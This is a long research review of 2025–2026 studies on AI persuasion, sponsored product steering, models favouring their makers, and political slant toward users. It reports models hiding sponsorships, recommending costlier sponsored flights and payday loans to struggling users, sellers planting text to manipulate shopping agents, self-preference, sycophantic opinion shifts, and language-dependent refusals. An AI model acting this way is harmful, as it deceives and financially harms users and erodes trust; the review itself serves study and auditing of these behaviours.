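An assistant can influence opinions as well as purchases. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, totalling 18,978 conversations, that compared AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

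The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had picked the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with the control group, but the AI models moved them 4.6 points more. The models also beat professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm by 5.9 points. Debaters who then had two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them still trailed it by about 4 points.

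The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Length may matter less than the number of claims. In *Just the Facts*, telling the AI to be concise halved its word count but removed only a third of its claims, and the AI remained about as persuasive.

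Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell the two apart. So the accuracy of what they learned depended on the people who trained and instructed the model.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the theories.

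Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. In their fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The donations matter because a change in someone's stated opinion is a poor guide to what they will do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), for the finding that effects on opinions and on actions can be uncorrelated.

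Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An earlier related experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Most of the decline may therefore happen early, although the two experiments used different models.

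### Whether persuasive AI gives power to its suppliers

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. First, rich companies, campaigns and governments might get better access to it than their rivals. Second, even if everyone had equal access, the firms that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. A campaign whose cause the firms excluded would be at a disadvantage, and power would pass to the firms rather than to either side.

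The experiments didn't test this argument, since they didn't vary who supplied the model or what it refused to do. The argument also depends on campaigns having few good alternatives. A campaign that one company turned away could use another company's model or run an open-weight model itself, so a single supplier's refusal would matter most if its model were much more persuasive than the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues also see a possible benefit for small charities and grassroots groups, which could afford skilled advocacy that only wealthy organisations can buy now.

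A campaign also has to get people to talk to its AI. One American political firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent over 3 million messages before the 2026 midterm elections, which led to some 35,000 conversations, a rate of a little over 1%. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong results from studies have not appeared in real politics, and *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also suggests that real influence may be harder to achieve than persuasion in an experiment. The company behind a popular assistant doesn't have the campaign's problem, because its users start the conversations, but it has no easy way to bring up a subject they haven't raised.

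### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of covert influence outside a survey. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

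Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

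Timing may explain part of the gap between 1 and 21 points, because the open conversation came after the period of ordinary use and its effect had less time to fade. If only about 15% of the effect remained after ten months, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the 21 points would shrink to about 3, which is still more than the covert chatbot's 1.

A shift of 1 point could matter in a close vote if a company produced it across hundreds of millions of users. But the experimental chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. A company promoting one position could not convert the users who already agreed with it, so the change across all its users would probably be smaller than 1 point. Eight weeks of covert argument on one subject therefore looks like a weak way to swing an election, although the experiment covered only one economic policy.

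### Why books moved more than opinions

The percentages from these experiments are on different scales. Salvi and colleagues counted which book people took, Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement from 0 to 100, and Velez and colleagues converted their results into answers to a yes-or-no question. So a 14-point rise in the choice of sponsored books is not fourteen times as much influence as a 1-point change in opinion about a policy. Even so, the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

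An assistant can influence users without hiding its intent. Hiding the promotion weakened its effect on book choices, and covert argument had far less effect than open argument in the eight-week experiment. But covert influence can still work, since the chatbot that hid its intent changed many people's choice of book within minutes.

People who ask a chatbot to recommend a book may never have heard of most of the titles, and the chatbot can influence them without contradicting anything they believe. Someone who already has an opinion on an economic policy has reasons to resist, and may rarely mention the policy to a chatbot. The average effect could be small because the covert arguments were weak, rare, or both. In the study of writers, the topic was assigned, so the biased system was certain to address it, and the writers' views did change. The people Costello and colleagues recruited had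 no firm opinion about the conspiracy theory they discussed, which may have made them easier to move in either direction.

A model's instructions also affect how persuasive it is. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models became much more persuasive when researchers told them to argue for one side, while their ordinary informational answers had no detectable effect on opinion. A political leaning picked up in training may therefore influence people much less than a deliberate instruction would.

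Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. By that definition, the debates over British policy were mostly persuasion, apart from the false claims, and the hidden promotion of books was manipulation. The experiments suggest that a firm could manipulate users most easily when they ask for help with an unfamiliar choice and act on the answer at once. Booking a flight fits that description better than voting does, although a traveller can see the price and compare it with others.

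### Years with an assistant that remembers

Eight weeks is short compared with the time people may spend with a personal agent. None of these experiments followed users for years with an assistant that remembers them. Repeated conversations could renew an effect that would otherwise fade, and trust might grow, but users might also learn to recognise a sales pitch.

An assistant's memory of its user already changes some answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports an experiment in which 160 American ChatGPT users asked the same questions with memory on and off, just before the 2026 midterms. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The answers differed mostly in emphasis, and only 2 of 576 gave outright voting advice. The experiment did not measure their effect on anyone's vote. A small tilt toward what people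 already think seems more likely to confirm their views than to change them, and nothing indicates that OpenAI intended it.

A firm could use the same memory deliberately. In the book experiment, people were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model tied it to their tastes, even though the model had only what they had told it in that session. An agent with access to a user's email and past purchases would have much more information. People in the experiment also chose from several books, whereas a personal agent may pick one flight and ask the user to approve it. None of these studies tested how often users reject such a proposal.

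It is also unclear how the device affects persuasion, because these experiments relied on text. If the AI's advantage over debaters came from how much it could write, a smart speaker might persuade less well than a screen, since people take in speech more slowly than they skim text, though a familiar voice might make up for that.

All of these effects also depend on the model following its instructions. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it almost always refused, but it promoted sponsored books about as effectively as the other four models.

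## Experiments on models: what they do when told to favour a sponsor

An operator can steer users through its assistant only if the model goes along. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily 23 models do so by having them sell flights for a travel site. In the system prompt, the researchers named a few sponsoring airlines and suggested that the model prioritise those airlines' flights. Because this was a suggestion, a model could decline it without breaking a rule.

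A user then asked for help choosing between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700. Details in the request suggested that the user was either well off or struggling. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

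In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular unsponsored airline, and the researchers recorded whether the model mentioned a sponsored flight and whether it disclosed the sponsorship. They also tested whether models would advertise study services while solving a maths problem, or recommend payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, to someone in serious financial trouble. The table gives the results for the newest models from five companies. Ranges show how results varied across reasoning settings and types of user.

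| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight unasked | Did not disclose the sponsorship when doing so | Recommended payday lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% | over 60% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% | over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% | over 60% |
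| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

(The paper's text gives lower figures for how often Claude brought up the sponsored flight, 28% to 50%.)

A model that did well on one test could do badly on another. Claude was the least willing to recommend the expensive flight and almost never suggested a payday lender, but it hardly ever told users that an airline was a sponsor. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service to users with a maths problem, while Claude did so in 25% of its replies and Grok in 47%. All the models also solved the problem.

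As in the book experiment, the models could favour a sponsor without lying. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. Across all the models, replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time and the fact that it was sponsored 65% of the time.

### Is this just obedience?

In a response to the paper, *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blog View from the Wing objects that the models were only following instructions, which is usually what we want from AI. It adds that the test is no evidence that ChatGPT or any other assistant steers its users.

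In these experiments, the researchers wrote the sponsorship instruction, so a model's obedience doesn't show that any company gives one. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) write in *Ads for Agents* that they know of only one audit of real chatbot advertising. It found that ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer and separate from it, as OpenAI promised. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) also points out that most research on AI product recommendations reaches models through the developer interface, and the consumer apps may behave differently.

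The first point explains much but not all of the models' behaviour. OpenAI's chain of command ranks the operator above the user, so a GPT model is behaving roughly as intended when it gives weight to a travel site's wishes. But in the payday test, the system prompt called for promotion only when it was "necessary for the user's benefit". A model could follow that instruction and still advise a person in debt against a payday loan, as Claude did. The other models in that test either misjudged what would benefit the user or ignored the condition.

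Instructions to protect the user did not always work. When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. This is hard to describe as obedience, and an operator who wants to protect users can't assume that one sentence in the system prompt will do so.

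On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the well-off users and 49% of the struggling ones. The blog also suggests that richer travellers might reasonably pay more for a better airline. Airline quality is a poor explanation for the gap because the sponsors were random, although an extra $700 does matter less to a rich person.

Wu and colleagues examined this by varying the user's wealth and the site's commission, then fitting a formula to each model's choices:

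log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission in dollars

Here α is the model's general leaning toward the sponsored flight, β is its sensitivity to what the user loses, and γ is its sensitivity to what the site earns. Most models leaned toward the sponsor and responded to the user's loss. Their response to the commission was inconsistent, and for some models a larger commission slightly reduced the chance of a sponsored recommendation.

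*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the model's rate of sponsored recommendations by only a few percentage points, whereas raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The model followed the instruction in much the same way whether doing so was worth $15 or $300 to the operator, so it was apparently not trying to make money for the site. The operator therefore still has to decide which airlines are worth promoting.

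### A reproduction, and three errors along the way

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 trials, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models did so in 53% of 200 trials. Several of the open-weight models are small enough to run on a laptop, and the OpenAI models are years old, so these rates are weak evidence about the best assistants of late 2026.

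The first version of the reproduction gave very different numbers because of three errors. Both papers used a second model as a judge to classify each reply. Maier and colleagues first limited the judge to 64 tokens per verdict. One judge used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded every reply as unclear, and the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%. With a higher token limit, the same judge gave a rate of 65%.

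Some models also returned their answers in a data field meant for reasoning. The software read only the usual field, so it stored these answers as blank replies, which made the models seem to mention sponsored flights less often than they did.

In the third case, the judge could see the tested model's reasoning as well as its answer. The reasoning often repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as telling the user about the sponsorship. Only 3% of replies seemed to conceal it, compared with about 96% in the original results for a comparable model.

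All three errors made the models look better behaved than they were. Maier and colleagues found each one by asking why their results differed from the published ones. This method is sensible but lopsided, because they would have had no reason to look for an error that moved their results toward the published ones. Agreement between the two papers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if Maier and colleagues had fixed their software before seeing the original results. They did publish every reply and every verdict, so others can check them.

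One of the agreements they report, between their α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the original 0.86, may not be an agreement, because the two values are probably on different scales. Their α is in log-odds, so 0.81 means a probability of about 69%. The original 0.86 probably means 86%, since the original values all lie between 0 and 1 and Wu and colleagues describe them as base rates.

The choice of judge matters even when the software works. On the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, three judges put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. Two OpenAI judges put the rate of concealed sponsorship at 33% and 34%, while an open-weight judge put it at 5%. In a related task, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models which of two advertising placements people would prefer. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their verdicts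 when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. The finding that Claude almost never disclosed sponsorship therefore deserves some caution, because it rests on one judge.

The researchers counted a reply as promoting payday lenders if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so these results don't depend on a judge. By that count, the open-weight models promoted payday lenders to people in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. But a reply that warned against payday loans would count too. The researchers put this overcount below 2% after reading 30 replies. Thirty is too few to show that, because even if none was wrongly counted, the true share could be as high as about 10%. Even then, the corrected figure for the open-weight models would still be well above 80%.

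Maier and colleagues conclude that the chat models of 2025 and 2026 don't refuse sponsored predatory products by default. They didn't test Claude, and the original result for Claude contradicts this conclusion.

### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also gave the user a way to resist, which the original experiment had not done. They added one of four short sentences to the user's request and left the sponsorship instruction in place.

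| What the user added | Sponsored recommendations, ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

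This result held under all three judges, with the open-weight models' rate for the table request never above 2%. Telling the models to disregard the sponsorship instruction nearly eliminated the sponsored recommendations, which confirms that the instruction had caused most of them.

The title *Just Ask for a Table* overstates the table's effect, though. The sentence that worked best also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open-weight models that instruction worked almost as well without the table. A user who can state such a rule has already made most of the decision. Such a rule is much harder to write for an insurance policy or a hotel, where the cheapest option may be bad.

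The method also requires that the model can see the better option. Here the software gave the model both flights. If an operator removed the $600 flight before the model received the list, a neutral table would contain only flights the operator was willing to sell.

The researchers recommend teaching people to ask for comparisons, which would be far cheaper than retraining every assistant. They also expect price-comparison sites to limit how much sponsors can overcharge. They concede that neither would help a person who needs money today very much.

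### Bias without an instruction to favour anyone

An operator may be able to make an assistant favour sponsors without mentioning them in its instructions. Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (September 2026) varied which party a shopping agent worked for, according to Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). Wadi and Ma state in their subtitle that the assigned role induces sponsorship bias.

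*Loyalty Capture* (2026) found something similar in business advice. It gave eight leading models information about an investment and changed only the two sentences of the system prompt that told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When models reported to the chief executive, their recommendations shifted toward the chief executive's personal incentives, and they often presented the result as objective advice.

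Some bias appeared without a prompt to favour a sponsor. In 325,000 trials with 13 models, *Et Tu, Brute?* found that personal agents varied their recommendations with the user's apparent wealth, and in most cases overrode wealthier users' preferences in favour of more expensive products. Hiding individual financial details didn't prevent this, because the agents could infer wealth from other information about the user. An operator could profit from this bias without writing an incriminating instruction.

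Li's own experiment is more reassuring about newer models, at least under mild pressure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked a simulated shopper one question, and then a separate recommender, which did not know who the sponsor was, chose between two products. Telling GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from selling one of the products, but that the model should remain helpful, changed none of the 40 choices, and the recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time with or without that instruction.

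This rose to 70% when GPT-6 Sol was given a more specific instruction to ask about the sponsored product's best feature and avoid asking about its rival's. Suppose the sponsored headphones are more comfortable, a rival pair is better in some other way, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A shopper who says comfort gets the sponsored pair, even if the rival's unmentioned advantage matters more to them than either.

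The shopper has answered truthfully, and the recommendation follows from the answer. A judge model rated the final recommendation in all 20 of the conversations it read as consistent with what the shopper had said. It flagged the problem only when asked whether the assistant's question covered the real trade-off. An auditor who checked only the final recommendations would miss the problem.

Li's test was very small, and all its products were built from one template with invented preferences. It also can't show that newer models resist sponsors better than those Wu and colleagues tested, because GPT-6 Sol chose a question rather than a flight.

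### Advertising aimed at the agent

Sellers can also try to influence an agent through the pages it reads. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on a simulated shop that placed some products in labelled sponsored slots near the top of the search results. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, bought the best product every time without these slots and 63.3% of the time with them. When the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot, the agent's purchases of it went from none in 60 trials to 48.

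By contrast, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that agents chose products marked "Sponsored" less often and those marked "Overall Pick" more often when everything else stayed the same, according to Columbia Business School's summary. The two results are compatible if a place near the top of the page attracts an agent more than the "Sponsored" label deters it. The models also differed, and an agent's settings may matter. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that a product's position affected agents' choices mainly when the agents used little reasoning.

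Sellers can go further and write text designed to manipulate an agent. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that such text could make real search assistants promote one seller's products and disparage its competitors'. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all of those sellers' products less often.

Pouryousef and colleagues looked for real advertising of this kind in November 2026. Agents often reach outside services, such as a shop's product search, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Of 101,363 openly accessible services that used it, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned ads when the researchers queried them. These counts are a lower bound, because many more services require a login.

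Of 6,499 ads the researchers found, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. When queries on the same subject showed an intention to buy, the ads were substantially different but no better disclosed. Most of the ads they could trace were affiliate links, which pay the service a commission if someone buys. Some of these may be attached to results the service would have returned anyway, so an affiliate link alone doesn't show that anyone steered the agent.

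The user sees a service's ad only through the agent's model, which may leave out the ad's label. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose that services mark each ad in a standard format, so that the user's app could show the label whatever the model wrote.

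## Audits of released models: whether they favour their makers or their makers' politics

In the flight tests, researchers instructed models to favour a sponsor. An audit measures how a released model behaves without such instructions. Finke and Casper used one to measure partiality, meaning how much more favourably a model treats its own maker than other companies. They found partiality in models from four of seven companies. It was substantial for xAI and small for the other three.

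### Bad news about the maker

Finke and Casper gathered negative news stories from the two years to April 2026 about seven AI companies. Most came from the New York Times and the technology forum Hacker News, and experts in AI policy and journalism suggested others. The researchers asked 21 models, three from each company, about 206 stories, using 25 question templates. Some templates asked for a summary, while others asked whether the article's author seemed fair, whether the company should change its leadership, or whether the user should keep a subscription. Finke and Casper preregistered the main test.

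Judge models scored each reply from 1 to 5 on its content, language and completeness, and the researchers averaged the three scores. Comparing raw averages would be misleading, because some stories are worse than others and some models are kinder to everyone. The analysis separates these influences:

Y = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θχ + ε

Y is the reply's score and μ is the overall average. The next four terms adjust for how favourable the model's replies are in general (α), the story (β), the judge (γ) and the template (ν), and ε is random error. χ is +½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ if it is about another company. θ is the extra favour the maker receives. It would be 0 if the model showed no partiality, and 1 if its replies were wholly favourable about its maker and wholly unfavourable about other companies.

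In a simplified example, a Grok model gives stories about xAI an average score of 3.0 and other stories 2.6, while rival models give them 2.5 and 2.7. Grok rates xAI 0.4 points more favourably than other companies, and its rivals rate xAI 0.2 points less favourably, so Grok's partiality is 0.6 points. Dividing by the scale's four-point span gives a θ of 0.15, which is close to the real estimate for xAI.

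| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, because effects that large almost never appeared when the researchers shuffled the data a million times. The intervals for Alibaba, Meta and Google include only effects smaller than the estimate for OpenAI, so the finding of "no evidence" for these companies does not just reflect a lack of data. But there were few stories about Alibaba and DeepSeek, and other stories might give different results for those two.

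OpenAI's estimate amounts to about 0.14 points on the five-point scale. No user could notice an effect that small in a conversation, and the researchers needed more than 4,600 replies from Claude models alone to measure Anthropic's. The effect could still matter when someone asks an assistant whether to stop paying for it, because a slightly gentler answer would add to the reasons people already have for staying with an assistant that remembers them.

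Two checks support the result. The judge models did not favour their own makers, and adjusting for stories that broke after a model's training data ended barely changed the estimates. The preregistered code reversed the scoring scale for two templates, an error the researchers corrected and reported.

Partiality is a relative measure, so it can't show whether the kinder or the harsher reply was more accurate. Part of the estimate for Anthropic may reflect Claude models doubting that the stories were real. A keyword search suggested that they questioned whether a story was genuine in 22% of replies about Anthropic and 9% of replies about other companies. But the two newer Claude models were the only ones in the audit that sometimes told users who had made them and advised some scepticism. In one reply, the model declined to say whether to boycott Anthropic because of "an obvious conflict of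 interest".

At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial of the three tested, or tied for least. Partiality fell clearly at DeepSeek, from 0.133 for V3.2 to 0.048 for V4 Pro, and at xAI, from 0.183 for Grok 4.20 to 0.130 for Grok 4.3. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the differences were within the margin of error. Finke and Casper suggest that models may be becoming fairer, that newer models may be better at recognising a test, or that the pattern is a coincidence. They had not preregistered this comparison.

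### Questions where the company should not matter

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their makers, using questions in which a company's name should make little or no difference to the answer. In one, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

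A model might reasonably read that question as asking about the company the user named. So the researchers also showed models a tweet arguing that language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). They tagged one company at the end of the tweet and asked how likely any company was to reach artificial general intelligence through language models. The tag is irrelevant to that question, but the two Claude models that showed a bias were still more optimistic when the researchers tagged Anthropic.

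In a third test, a user had an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another. The user asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. Every Claude model tested described the research as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when Anthropic was the current employer. Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful. It did so in 50% of its replies when Anthropic had made the offer and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer, and its summary of the paper favoured leaving somewhat more in the first case. As in the book experiment, checking the facts would not expose the bias, because the paper is real.

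Claude Fable 5 mentioned the conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when Anthropic had made the offer, but the other models almost never mentioned a possible bias in this test. On the bubble question, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning, but not whether it had affected the estimate.

Coding agents showed a weaker version of the same bias when they graded other models' work. The researchers took answers from a single model, randomly labelled them as the work of four different models, and asked each agent to pick the best. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose answers with the Claude Opus 3 label 37% of the time and those with the GPT-4o label 26%. OpenAI's Codex preferred answers with the GPT-4o label on everyday tasks but not on the proofs. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, removed the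 bias in both.

These tests are a poor way to rank companies. The researchers developed most of them on Claude, so the tests were more likely to find Claude's weaknesses than other models'. A model with no measured bias may also just have no preference between the companies.

### A preference that follows the name

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, used a word-association task from psychology. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of words such as "love" and "terrible", and asked it to write one of the names after each word. In the public chat apps, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched good words with their own names and bad words with a rival's name 87% to 98% of the time.

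GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers used OpenAI's developer interface, where the model scored 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini. They suspected that the app's system prompt made the difference, because it tells the model that it is ChatGPT. Adding one line saying so brought the scores back above 90%. When the researchers instead told GPT-4o that it was Gemini or Claude, its scores fell below 1%, so it favoured the rival almost every time. A false identity usually had the same effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but when the researchers told it that it was GPT, its preference faded without reversing.

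The name alone did not explain the preference, since a prompt saying "You are not ChatGPT" did not make a model favour ChatGPT. Instructions to be neutral did not remove the bias in Gemini. However, these scores exaggerate how much the preference would matter in use. The task forces a choice for every word, so even a slight leaning can produce a lopsided result, and people don't choose an assistant by matching names to words. Lehr and colleagues also found the preference when models assessed job candidates and AI technologies, which is closer to ordinary use.

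The three papers agree about Claude but not about the other two makers they all cover.

| Maker | Own name matched with good words, 2025 apps | Partiality on bad news | Forecasts and job advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 93–97% | +0.047 | Favoured Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 90–98% | +0.036 | No clear bias |
| Google | 87–93% | −0.011, consistent with zero | Slightly against Google |

The papers tested different generations of models, which may explain some of their disagreement. They also measured different things: which words models associate with a name, how gently a model handles a damaging story, and whether an irrelevant name changes a forecast. Google's results show that word associations poorly predict the other two. Finke and Casper's measure is closest to what a user would normally mean by a model favouring its maker, and the tests by Betley and colleagues are closest to measuring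 steering.

The word-association result also suggests a weakness in the news audit. Finke and Casper tested the models through OpenRouter rather than through the companies' own apps, where a system prompt usually tells the model its name. If partiality depends on the model being told its name, the models could be more partial in the apps than the audit found.

### The politics of companies and countries

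A maker's political influence is harder to measure than its commercial interest, because there is no agreed neutral answer to compare answers with. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing models only with one another. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages, then asked the same model in a new conversation how positive each description was. The models never had to state a political opinion, so the test is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is.

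The answers varied with a model's region of origin and the language of the question. American models answering in English were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's was more positive about people linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's about people linked to central planning.

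The title overstates the evidence. Buyl and colleagues compared models by country and company but did not measure what the models' creators believe, and they write that they did not aim to identify causes. Their comparison also placed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models closer to Grok than to Gemini, which is hard to explain if each model reflects its owners' politics. The models date from late 2024, so the rankings may have changed.

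Whether a chatbot answers at all can also depend on the language of the question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a test by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English. A company may be more cautious where an answer could cause it trouble, so the difference need not reflect Google's politics.

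### Answers that move toward the user

Models often give liberals and conservatives different answers, which they would not do if their makers imposed one political line. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models, in which otherwise identical users revealed different views before asking a question. On a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma refused to take a position for any user.

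Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of those conservative users got a liberal answer and others a conservative one. This pattern serves no obvious political goal, and an audit that counted refusals as moderate answers would miss it.

All six models adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but none did on Nazism. On climate change, Grok 4.3 moved the furthest from the scientific consensus, which scored 10. Its answers averaged 9.6 for users who had said nothing about themselves and 6.8 for strong sceptics.

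A user's choice of words can change which side a model takes on a political question. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models matched pairs of questions that differed in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On average, open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs and closed models in 4.2%. Individual models differed widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched in 20.9% of pairs, while the closed models from Anthropic and Google did so in less than 1%. Such terms carry different assumptions as well as tones, so not every switch is an error.

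In the same experiments, telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative moved its answers toward that user's side. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Information about race, gender, age and education had little effect. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on Brazilian politics and, according to Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, found that they also moved toward the user's declared ideology.

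AI assistants tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. A likely cause is that companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A sycophantic assistant mostly confirms what its users already think, so it would be a poor tool for spreading its owner's opinions.

However, a sycophantic model can still reflect its owner's influence, because a company can affect how far its model adapts and to whom. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok on abortion. In February 2026, Grok 3 adapted to users on both sides, and its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2 when it took a position. By July, Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives, but its answers to strongly liberal users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. If refusals counted as moderate, the overall average hardly changed, from 5.1 to 4.7. The shift matches Elon Musk's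 public statements about Grok's politics, but Timoneda notes that the conversations don't show whether xAI intended it.

Such a policy is harder to detect than a single political line, because each user sees only their own answer and can't know what someone with different views would have received. An audit of political slant therefore has to vary the user as well as the question. A test with neutral wording and no information about the user, like the one by Buyl and colleagues, measures only a model's default position.

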